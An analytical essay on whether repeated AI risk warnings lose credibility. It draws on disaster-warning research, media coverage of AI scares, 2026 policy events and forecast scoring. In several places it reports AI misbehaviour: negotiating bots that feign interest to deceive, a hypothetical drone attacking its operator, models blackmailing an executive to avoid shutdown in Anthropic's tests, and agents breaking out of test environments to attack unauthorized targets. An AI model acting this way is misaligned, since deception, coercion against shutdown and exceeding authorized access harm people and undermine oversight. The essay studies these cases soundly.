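The cry-wolf effect is the loss of attention to later warnings after earlier ones prove false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described laboratory studies of it in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told participants that they were about to receive an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and later threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time, including in physical signs such as heart rate.

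His experiments show that a false alarm can reduce fear, but they couldn't test whether it stops people from protecting themselves, because the participants could do nothing about the shock. A person who has heard many fire alarms may feel calm and still leave the building.

Deaths and injuries are a more direct measure. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After accounting for other factors that affect casualties, it found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A typical difference in that share (one standard deviation) was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

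Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms might also have tornadoes that are harder to forecast or buildings that offer less protection, and a statistical model can account for these differences only if the researchers measured them.

Surveys have tended to find less of an effect. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), questioned 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. The actual false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People didn't know the rate and overestimated how accurate warnings were. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter reached a similar conclusion about hurricanes in *Crying wolf* (1998). Two hurricanes threatened South Carolina in the summer of 1996 but came ashore in North Carolina, and the first false alarm had little influence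 on people's decisions about the second hurricane.

These studies don't necessarily conflict. If false alarms lead only a few people in a hundred to ignore the next warning, a survey could easily miss the change, though those few might account for many of the deaths. People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Hurricane evacuees could also see on the news that the storm was real and had turned, which may damage a forecaster's reputation less than a warning about a storm that never existed.

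### What carries over to AI

A tornado warning covers a particular place and usually expires within an hour, so residents learn quickly whether it was false. Many of the AI warnings have no date, so people can't tell when to count one as a false alarm. Vague warnings may therefore lose their audience more slowly than tornado warnings do. They may also fail to hold people's attention at all, as the 6 percent in The Argument's poll suggests.

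The clearest candidates for false alarms are restricted releases, because the public can see a company withhold a model and later sell something similar. People who brought up GPT-2 when Anthropic restricted Mythos were holding OpenAI's record against Anthropic. When the National Weather Service gets a warning wrong, it loses credibility itself. An AI company that exaggerates gets the publicity for itself but shares the loss of credibility with everyone else who warns about AI, including academics with nothing to sell.

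People who shelter from a tornado that doesn't come also lose only about an hour, while a six-month halt to AI training would cost companies a great deal. Those companies and their investors therefore have a much stronger reason to remember the last false alarm.

So far the polls show no general loss of concern. Pew's figure was 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026, even though no catastrophe happened in between. This is only weak evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because AI systems also became far more capable in those years, which could have kept concern high while trust in the people giving warnings declined. Politico's question about sincerity would be a better test if pollsters repeated it. If the share who suspect marketing rose above 26 percent after another year or two of warnings without a disaster, that would suggest the warnings were losing credibility.

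Another experiment suggests that people who give warnings can limit the damage from false alarms by stating the probability of the danger. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly increase how often participants followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing did, and it also improved their decisions. Participants who know that the chance of ice is 30 percent have less reason to feel misled when no ice forms.

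The road-salting result suggests that warnings should be more specific, at least when people hear them often enough to compare them with what happens. The blogger who searched for failed predictions had given fellow campaigners the opposite advice, to be less specific so that they wouldn't be accused of crying wolf. Nobody can learn from experience how to interpret a 10 percent chance of extinction. But an AI company could give probabilities for smaller events that people can check within a year, such as whether criminals will use a model like Mythos to shut down a hospital.

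## How journalists and governments respond

A journalist who reports a danger warning may shorten it, exaggerate it, or add a danger that the source never described. Readers can check the source to see who introduced an error, because a researcher shouldn't lose credibility for a warning that a newspaper made up.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to negotiate. They collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls. The items were worth different numbers of points to each person, and neither could see the other's values. A chatbot learned to imitate these conversations, then practised against a second chatbot to win more points. When both learned from the practice, their messages drifted away from normal English, so the researchers let only one learn.

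The paper came out in June 2017 and mentioned the drift in the bots' language only briefly. At the end of July, the press reacted with alarm to messages in which one bot mostly repeated the words "to me". Gizmodo collected headlines including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian news programme declared an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017).

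Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, replied that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as "shutting down AI", Netimperative reported. In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a Facebook spokesperson said the change was made because the invented shorthand wasn't what the researchers had set out to study. The Register's debunking was slightly inaccurate, since it said Facebook had found and fixed a software bug, while the paper describes a choice about how to train the bots.

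The researchers had reported something more relevant to safety than the garbled English people panicked about. Their bots sometimes feigned interest in a worthless item so they could later concede it, and the paper called this learning to deceive.

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, told The Register that corporate laboratories deserved some of the blame for hype because they promoted their results aggressively. That may be true in general, but the Facebook researchers had not warned of any danger, as reporters could have learned by reading the paper, which was free.

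### The drone that killed its operator

The error in the 2023 drone story began with its source, Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May, he described an AI-controlled drone that had to destroy missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision. In his account, training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the missiles, so it killed the operator for getting in the way. After more training taught it not to do that, it attacked the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

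Gizmodo reported that the society's published summary called this a "simulated test", and news sites repeated the claim. On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". The story was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson confirmed to Full Fact that the service had run no such simulation (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). Full Fact could not find out who had come up with the scenario.

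On the day of the correction, someone posted an Instagram video that presented the drone's behaviour as fact. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, traced the claim to Hamilton's talk and rated it false.

Hamilton stood by his general point, saying the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome". After the correction, he was claiming only that this could happen, not that it had. He may be right, but anyone who had believed him because of the test no longer had that reason.

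Reporters who used the society's summary quoted it accurately, and Hamilton's job made him easy to believe. But the summary read like an anecdote. A reporter could have asked who ran the simulation, when, and how many times the drone behaved this way, and a call to the Air Force would probably have stopped the story.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic first described its blackmail experiments in May 2025, in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4. In June it published *Agentic Misalignment*, which covered 16 models from several developers. Each model managed email for an invented company and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

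Some headlines left out the fictional setting. In May, the technology site TechCrunch wrote in a headline that Anthropic's new model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline. The article explained that the scenario was set at a fictional company, but someone who read only the headline could easily have thought the model had threatened real staff.

No one had to retract the headline, because it was true of the test, but it left out how the test was designed. Anthropic had deliberately given the model few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement, and the company said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The 96 percent figure shows that the model can resort to blackmail, but not how often it would do so in real use, just as an experiment designed to make nearly everyone lie wouldn't show how often people lie at work.

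Anthropic also checked whether Claude treated the scenario as a test. Claude chose blackmail in 55 percent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This weakens the objection that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, if what it writes reliably reflects how it treats the situation.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this whole line of work in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it to studies from the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning language. Scientists in those studies relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human motives into the animals. The criticism is about what the experiments mean, so even a reporter who described the test perfectly would have needed to ask an outside expert.

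### Who gets quoted, and who checks

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, analysed 760 articles about AI published by six British news outlets over eight months of that year. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people quoted or cited worked in industry, almost twice the share from universities. About 12 percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

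The study predates ChatGPT, so the balance may have changed since. It also counted speakers, which doesn't show whether reporters checked their claims. Jones complained in October 2026 that journalists repeat round-number estimates of extinction risk and "seldom ask for evidence", but he didn't count how often this happens.

Health journalism has better figures. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original research and with the news stories that followed. A third of the releases overstated a correlation, for example by presenting it as cause and effect. 81 percent of news stories did the same when the release had overstated the correlation, compared with 18 percent when it had not.

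The researchers only observed these patterns, so they couldn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration. Still, the gap is large, which suggests that many reporters repeat a source's wording without checking it against the research. If AI reporting is similar, the company's announcement is the first place to check when a headline seems exaggerated. Sumner and colleagues also found little sign that exaggerated releases got more coverage, so a company that avoids exaggeration may not lose much coverage.

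### The warnings of September 2026

In the summer before the September warnings, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the means to slow development.

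Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He accused his two former employers of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". MPR News wrote that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported more than 100 million *views* within days, a weaker claim because one person can produce many views.

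Stanciuc (2026) writes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's argument was narrower than most summaries of it. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

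On Saturday 12 September their chief executive joined in. Amodei wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

- Embedded evaluators: outside experts get the access of an employee, so they can check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Coordination among companies in democratic countries: they agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
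- Coordination among governments: the United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian states, as far as anyone can verify them.

He was not asking companies to stop training models. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had "made little sense", because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Altman promised similar outside oversight at OpenAI. He also said the company did not have to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

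President Trump had already dismissed fears of extinction that Thursday. On Sunday, he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that he wanted to stay ahead of China. He acknowledged that guardrails were possible but said "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described him as treating AI mainly as a contest between the United States and China.

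The people involved relied on very different evidence:

| Who | What they relied on |
|---|---|
| Coxon | What he had seen in three years at two AI companies |
| Hubinger | His own estimate of the risk, and the lack of a plan for superintelligence |
| Amodei | AI speeding up its own development, and the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents |
| Altman and Musk | Amodei's argument, which they endorsed |
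| Trump | The race with China, and his distrust of the people raising the alarm |
| Sceptical writers | The companies' motives, past predictions, and the lack of published proof |

Amodei's evidence was the easiest for outsiders to check, because METR, an independent evaluator, had investigated the break-in. METR's findings support his claim that a group of agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. The findings don't show that such a group could take over the internet within a year, since that depends on how fast the agents improve. Altman's and Musk's agreement adds little evidence, because they run competing companies with similar interests and were responding to the same essay.

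### The sceptical press

Sceptical articles followed within days. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions had been wrong. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour interpreted the warnings as a demand for more investment, because they imply that a technology that could destroy everyone must deserve a huge share of society's money.

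Coxon's job therefore made some people trust him more and others trust him less. Both sides have a point. Someone who trains models can see how fast they improve before the public does, but that work gives him much less insight into whether a more capable model would kill anyone. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) blurred this distinction by introducing him as a "former safety researcher", though he had worked on pretraining and assessing danger had not been his job.

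Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, criticized the coverage most harshly. He wrote that Coxon had provided "zero evidence" and had spent only four months at Anthropic, yet outlets such as the New York Times still gave Coxon admiring coverage. His complaint about evidence is fair to Coxon's posts, which relied on readers trusting an insider's impression, but less fair to Amodei's essay, which linked to METR's investigation.

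Bode also distorted the warning he was attacking. He described Coxon's main concern as software that had "gone sentient" and was already thinking about killing everyone. In the posts that MPR News quoted, Coxon wrote that AI systems "will soon be superhuman" and did not mention sentience. Bode replaced a prediction about future abilities with a claim about present feelings, which is much easier to ridicule. Checking a debunking against its source is as important as checking the warning itself.

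In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supposed for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern was genuine. He objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, was preparing to sell shares, and should not get to write the rules. This argument holds even if the warning is entirely true. Many Americans expressed a similar view in polls that month, saying they feared the technology and distrusted the people running it.

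As late as 22 September, Linehan (2026) complained in the column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Much of that coverage was about whether the speakers were sincere, which takes less time and technical knowledge to write about than whether AI is speeding up its own development.

### From Bletchley to Paris

Governments have reacted to some warnings within hours and dismissed others. To understand why, it helps to ask whether they knew at the time of a warning from a company or expert, the results of independent tests, or something that had already gone wrong.

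In 2023 governments had mostly warnings to go on. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement was published with their signatures. On 7 June he announced an international summit on AI safety, which was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

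No AI system had caused a catastrophe, and governments had hardly any tests of their own. Sunak said that people shouldn't lose sleep over the risk of extinction. The warnings shaped the agenda, since the summit focused on the dangers they described. But Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in AI, and ChatGPT had made the subject popular, so he might have held some kind of summit without the warnings.

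The summit's most useful result was government testing of AI models, which offered a way to rely less on warnings. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute to do this testing, and the United States announced a similar body. The British institute later became the AI Security Institute, and its tests of Claude Mythos Preview gave outsiders some of their best evidence about the model. The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI's risks, with Yoshua Bengio leading the work.

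Bengio's team published the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025. Less than two weeks later, on 10 and 11 February, governments held their next summit in Paris. France had named it the AI Action Summit and used it to promote investment, and safety was no longer the main subject. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about opportunity and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity.

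This change is easier to explain by politics than by new evidence that AI was safe. The United States had a new president, and a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had just alarmed American investors. Bengio's report, meanwhile, had described growing evidence for several risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some officials may also have noticed that the disasters feared in 2023 had not happened, though the warnings had rarely given a date. Nobody can tell from public speeches how much that influenced them.

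### Mythos, the summer incidents and Congress

The response to Mythos in April 2026 was much faster. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell, whose agency helps supervise banks, met the heads of large American banks on the day Anthropic announced the model. No outsider had published a test of Mythos by then, but the two men may have learned more from private briefings than the announcement contained.

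Acting on an untested warning was reasonable here because a meeting takes a few busy people only an afternoon, and a bank that repairs its software benefits even if the new model turns out to be ordinary. Waiting for Epoch AI's review of the evidence would have delayed Bessent and Powell by about two months. The meeting shows that they took the possibility seriously, but later writers shouldn't cite it as evidence that they had confirmed the danger.

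The Trump administration reacted within a day to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, but in September it rejected a slowdown. The announcement pointed to particular flaws that banks and software makers could fix without conceding anything to China. Amodei's essay asked the government to help American companies move more slowly, which Trump thought would risk the American lead. Officials may respond as much to what a warning asks them to give up or risk as to the evidence behind it.

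In other cases, it is harder to tell what prompted a government to act. In early August the US government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release, though The Times of Israel reported that its terms remained unclear. The review followed the summer's break-ins, the Mythos warning, months of independent tests, and the letter from AI employees. Any of these could have prompted it, and officials may have been planning it for longer.

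The News International credited Coxon's resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The resignation more likely drew attention to work that had already begun, since the article appeared four days after his posts and laws take longer than that to draft. Garekar, by contrast, reported that Congress was divided and that major safety legislation looked unlikely before a serious incident.

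In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a federal law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. None has become law, but each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

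The SAFE AI Act reflects both a warning and an incident. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as Amodei suggested in September, when he borrowed the idea from banking. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended, which is roughly what happened in July when OpenAI's agents broke into a company.

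## Scoring forecasts with numbers

When Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell summoned bankers over Mythos, nobody had published a probability that criminals would use such a model against a bank. This will make it hard to judge later how accurate the warning was. If a speaker gives probabilities for enough warnings, listeners can later check whether the speaker tended to overstate or understate the danger.

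### The Brier score

By 1950, meteorologists had been arguing about how to grade forecasts for over half a century. Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters would say something other than what they believed to get a better score. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a scoring method that gives them no reason to do this.

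The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. It is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 1 for the worst possible one. Brier counted the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scores are twice as large as scores calculated the way they are today.

Suppose experts warn of ten harms and three of them happen. If a forecaster gave each one a 30 percent chance, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.49 for each harm that happened and 0.09 for each that didn't. Her score is the average, (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) ÷ 10, or 0.21. An alarmist who said 90 percent each time scores 0.57, and a complacent forecaster who said 5 percent scores 0.27. Both do worse than she does, and worse than someone who knows nothing and says 50 percent every time, who scores 0.25.

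A forecaster who gives the same number f every time scores 0.21 + (f − 0.3)² in this example. That score is best when f is 30 percent, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 30 percent should say so.

Brier's example also had ten forecasts, with rain on three of the days. His forecaster varied the probability from day to day and could partly tell wet days from dry ones, so he scored about 0.095 on today's scale, less than half of 0.21.

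### Calibration curves and the logarithmic score

A calibration curve shows whether a forecaster tends to overstate or understate probabilities. It sorts the forecasts into groups, such as all those between 20 and 40 percent, and plots how often the events in each group happened against the probability the forecaster gave. The points lie close to the diagonal if the forecaster is well calibrated. Points below the diagonal mean that the forecaster overstated the chances.

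Brier made a table of this kind for 85 rain forecasts. Rain was more common when the stated probability was higher, but it rained only about half the time after forecasts of 80 percent or more. Someone whose danger warnings follow this pattern exaggerates but is still worth listening to, because listeners can learn to adjust the probabilities downward.

Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. The forecaster who said 30 percent ten times was perfectly calibrated, but she gave no hint about which three harms to prepare for.

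The logarithmic score penalizes forecasters more heavily for nearly ruling out something that then happens. It is the negative of the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. The table shows both scores for the ten harms.

| Probability given each time | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
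| 90% | 0.57 | 1.64 |

The difference matters most for rare disasters. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a 1 percent chance, another gives it 0.01 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 1.00, although the first expert thought the disaster a hundred times as likely. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, and a forecast of 0 percent would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

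### Too few warnings, with too much in common

Both scores need many forecasts. Suppose a speaker warns of 22 independent harms and correctly gives each a 10 percent chance. The chance that none of them happens is still about 10 percent (0.9 to the 22nd power is 0.098). So 22 warnings without a disaster are some evidence that the speaker exaggerated, but not proof.

How strongly a run of quiet outcomes counts against an alarmed expert depends on the forecast it is compared with. Suppose the alarmed expert put the chance of harm at 10 percent in each of 22 independent cases, a calmer expert put it at 1 percent, and no harm occurred in any of them. That result had about a 10 percent probability under the alarmed expert's forecasts and 80 percent under the calmer expert's. A listener who began evenly split between the two should now have only about 11 percent confidence in the alarmed expert,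 down from 48 percent after the first quiet outcome.

But this calculation assumes that the warnings are independent, and many AI warnings aren't. Warnings about cyberattacks, biological weapons and job losses may all rest on the same belief that AI will keep improving quickly. In the extreme case, all 22 harms happen if that belief is right and none happens if it is wrong. If the belief has a 10 percent chance of being right, the chance that none of the 22 harms happens is 90 percent instead of 10, and a listener learns no more from the whole series than from a single warning. Likewise, if all 22 harms happened, the speaker would have been right about only one thing.

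Forecasters also borrow from each other. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast for the scenario "AI 2027". Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) acknowledges that the company and the scenario's team had both relied heavily on the same trend in how long a coding task AI can complete. The trend came from METR, the evaluator that investigated the summer's break-in. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member of the AI 2027 team says he chose a key number partly by deferring to two other forecasters. That may well have improved his forecast, but it makes agreement among the three weaker evidence than if each had reached his or her view independently.

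### Forecasts of extinction

Nobody can directly score an extinction forecast such as Hubinger's, so the only practical test is to check nearer-term predictions that follow from the same reasoning, such as how soon AI will automate its own development.

Nearer predictions help only if people who reject the reasoning would have predicted something else. Almost everybody expects benchmark scores to rise, so correctly predicting that they will is weak support for a theory of catastrophe. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect something slower and messier make similar predictions about the period before very powerful AI exists. Eli Lifland, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, replied that there would be evidence before then but it would need careful interpretation, and he worried that people wouldn't change their minds.

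The best attempt to test the link found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. It used a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting world events) took part. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* measures accuracy on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

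This means that a good record on short-term questions in general is not a reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk. It doesn't show that short-term predictions are useless, since only some of the 38 questions were about AI. The individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always predicts no change can score well for years but will give no warning when an unlikely event does happen.

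### Whether acting was right

Whether a forecast was accurate is a separate question from whether people were right to act on it. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. If the harm has probability p, the average loss from doing nothing is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when p is greater than C/L. With C = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 2 percent.

Suppose people face 100 such harms, each with a 5 percent chance. If they take every precaution, they spend 100. If they take none, about five of the harms happen and cost 250 in total. Taking the precautions is clearly better, even though about 95 of them will seem wasted. When a precaution costs much less than the loss it would prevent, most justified warnings are not followed by harm.

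The less useful adviser can therefore get the better Brier score. With the same 5 percent harms, an alarmist who says 90 percent each time can expect a poor score of 0.77, and an adviser who says 1 percent can expect a good score of 0.049. But 1 percent is below the threshold, so the second adviser's listeners take no precautions and lose 250, while the alarmist's listeners take them all and spend 100. If each precaution cost 25 instead of 1, the threshold would be 50 percent, and the alarmist's listeners would spend 2,500 to avoid losing 250.

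The rule is reliable only if its inputs are sound. If a precaution prevents the harm only half the time, the threshold doubles to 4 percent. If someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, the threshold falls to zero, and the rule justifies any precaution against any imaginable catastrophe, even a precaution that creates dangers of its own. For a measure as expensive as a long halt to AI training, people will disagree about C and L as much as about the probability.

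### Grading "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is the most closely graded warning about AI. The AI Futures Project, a small team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published it in April 2025. It describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone.

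The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely. His median, the year by which he saw a 50 percent chance, was already 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

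A story is also harder to score than a list of forecasts, because every added detail makes the whole less likely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the team gave a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals it imagined for its AI. It would be unfair to call the whole scenario wrong if that detail fails, and equally unfair to count the detail only if it comes true.

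The team tried to avoid this problem by grading speed. For each measurable prediction, it compared how fast the world had moved with how fast the story had, so that 100 percent means on schedule. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace in 2025 at about 65 percent. The results were uneven:

- Programming: the scenario had scores on a standard coding test rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5, about a fifth of the predicted rise.
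- Revenue: OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- Valuation: OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a level the leading company in the story had reached in June.

The 65 percent comes from averaging whole categories. Averaging the 15 predictions one by one gives 75 percent, and taking their median gives 84. The team preferred the first method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less important than what AI can do. That reason is sensible, and the method gave the least flattering of the three figures, but another grader could defend 84 percent using the same data.

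Progress on METR's coding tasks was at 104 percent of the pace predicted by the team's model, but at only 66 percent of the pace shown in a graph the team had shared, which contained an error. The first figure is better for judging the model, while the second is better for judging what the public heard.

As more data arrived, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note in July 2026 raising the overall figure to about 75 percent. An August regrade gave 70 to 90 percent. Part of the August increase may have come from dropping older predictions, including those about coding scores, which had been far off.

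### Later dates, then much earlier ones

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, kept changing their forecasts while they were grading it. The table gives their median dates for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
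|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (in December) | 2050 (in July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers treated the later dates forecast in January 2026 as a retreat. Several compared the old mode with a new median, which put Kokotajlo's shift at about three and a half years, although his median had moved by about two and a half.

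The team had rebuilt its forecasting model in December 2025. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less in the meantime. In April 2026 the team shifted its forecasts towards earlier dates again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites faster progress on METR's tasks and the quality of new coding agents. It also gives a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that automation would come soon, so the team's forecasts aren't fully independent support for what those companies say.

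In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the AI 2027 team's figure that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help.

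Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now thought that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the AI that could replace researchers soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

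### What a revision shows about calibration

These moves don't prove that the team was guessing, as sceptics may think, or that it was honest, as admirers may think. Measuring calibration means comparing probabilities with outcomes, and the milestones haven't arrived, so there is nothing to score yet. A forecaster whose median is 2030 also gives some chance to 2027, and may have been well calibrated all along.

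According to the November revision, even the team's most aggressive model in August gave less than a 4 percent chance to AI speeding up progress as much as METR's report implies. Events given a 4 percent chance by a well-calibrated forecaster happen about once in 25 times, and this team makes many forecasts, so one such miss is not strong evidence of poor calibration. But this quantity was central to the team's dates, and in December the lower estimate of it had been a main reason for moving those dates later.

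The surprise also depends on an estimate rather than an observed event. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR judged the difficulty of its test questions, and METR removed some of the evidence about the causes of the acceleration from the public version. If the true figure is near 1.1, the August forecast was fine and the November forecast was an overreaction.

The direction of past revisions gives a weaker clue. If a forecaster can already tell that next year's evidence will make an event seem more likely, she should raise its probability today. Her revisions should therefore go in both directions, without a pattern she could have predicted. Lifland's recorded medians moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, which suggests he was reacting too slowly to new evidence. Since then they have moved both earlier and later.

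Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, made a similar complaint about everyone who changed their dates after METR's report. He thought they should have updated earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. He agreed with the direction of their changes but put the chance of an AI able to replace the best researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. By the end of 2027, we will know which forecast was closer, though one outcome won't show who is better calibrated.

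### How scoring goes wrong

Choosing which warnings to count is an easy way to distort a record. State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, avoids this by publishing the result of every forecast it makes. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial ones. Even a complete list is little help in judging calibration if the forecasts have no probabilities. A 48 percent hit rate is impressive if each prediction had a 30 percent chance of coming true, but poor if each had a 90 percent chance.

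Vague wording makes a forecast hard to score, even when everybody is trying to be fair. Anthropic predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, but *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, found it unclear what probability the company meant. Some of Anthropic's statements, such as "we expect", suggested more than 50 percent, and others suggested less. Redwood also noted that if a company kept its best models private, outsiders might not know for some time whether the prediction had come true.

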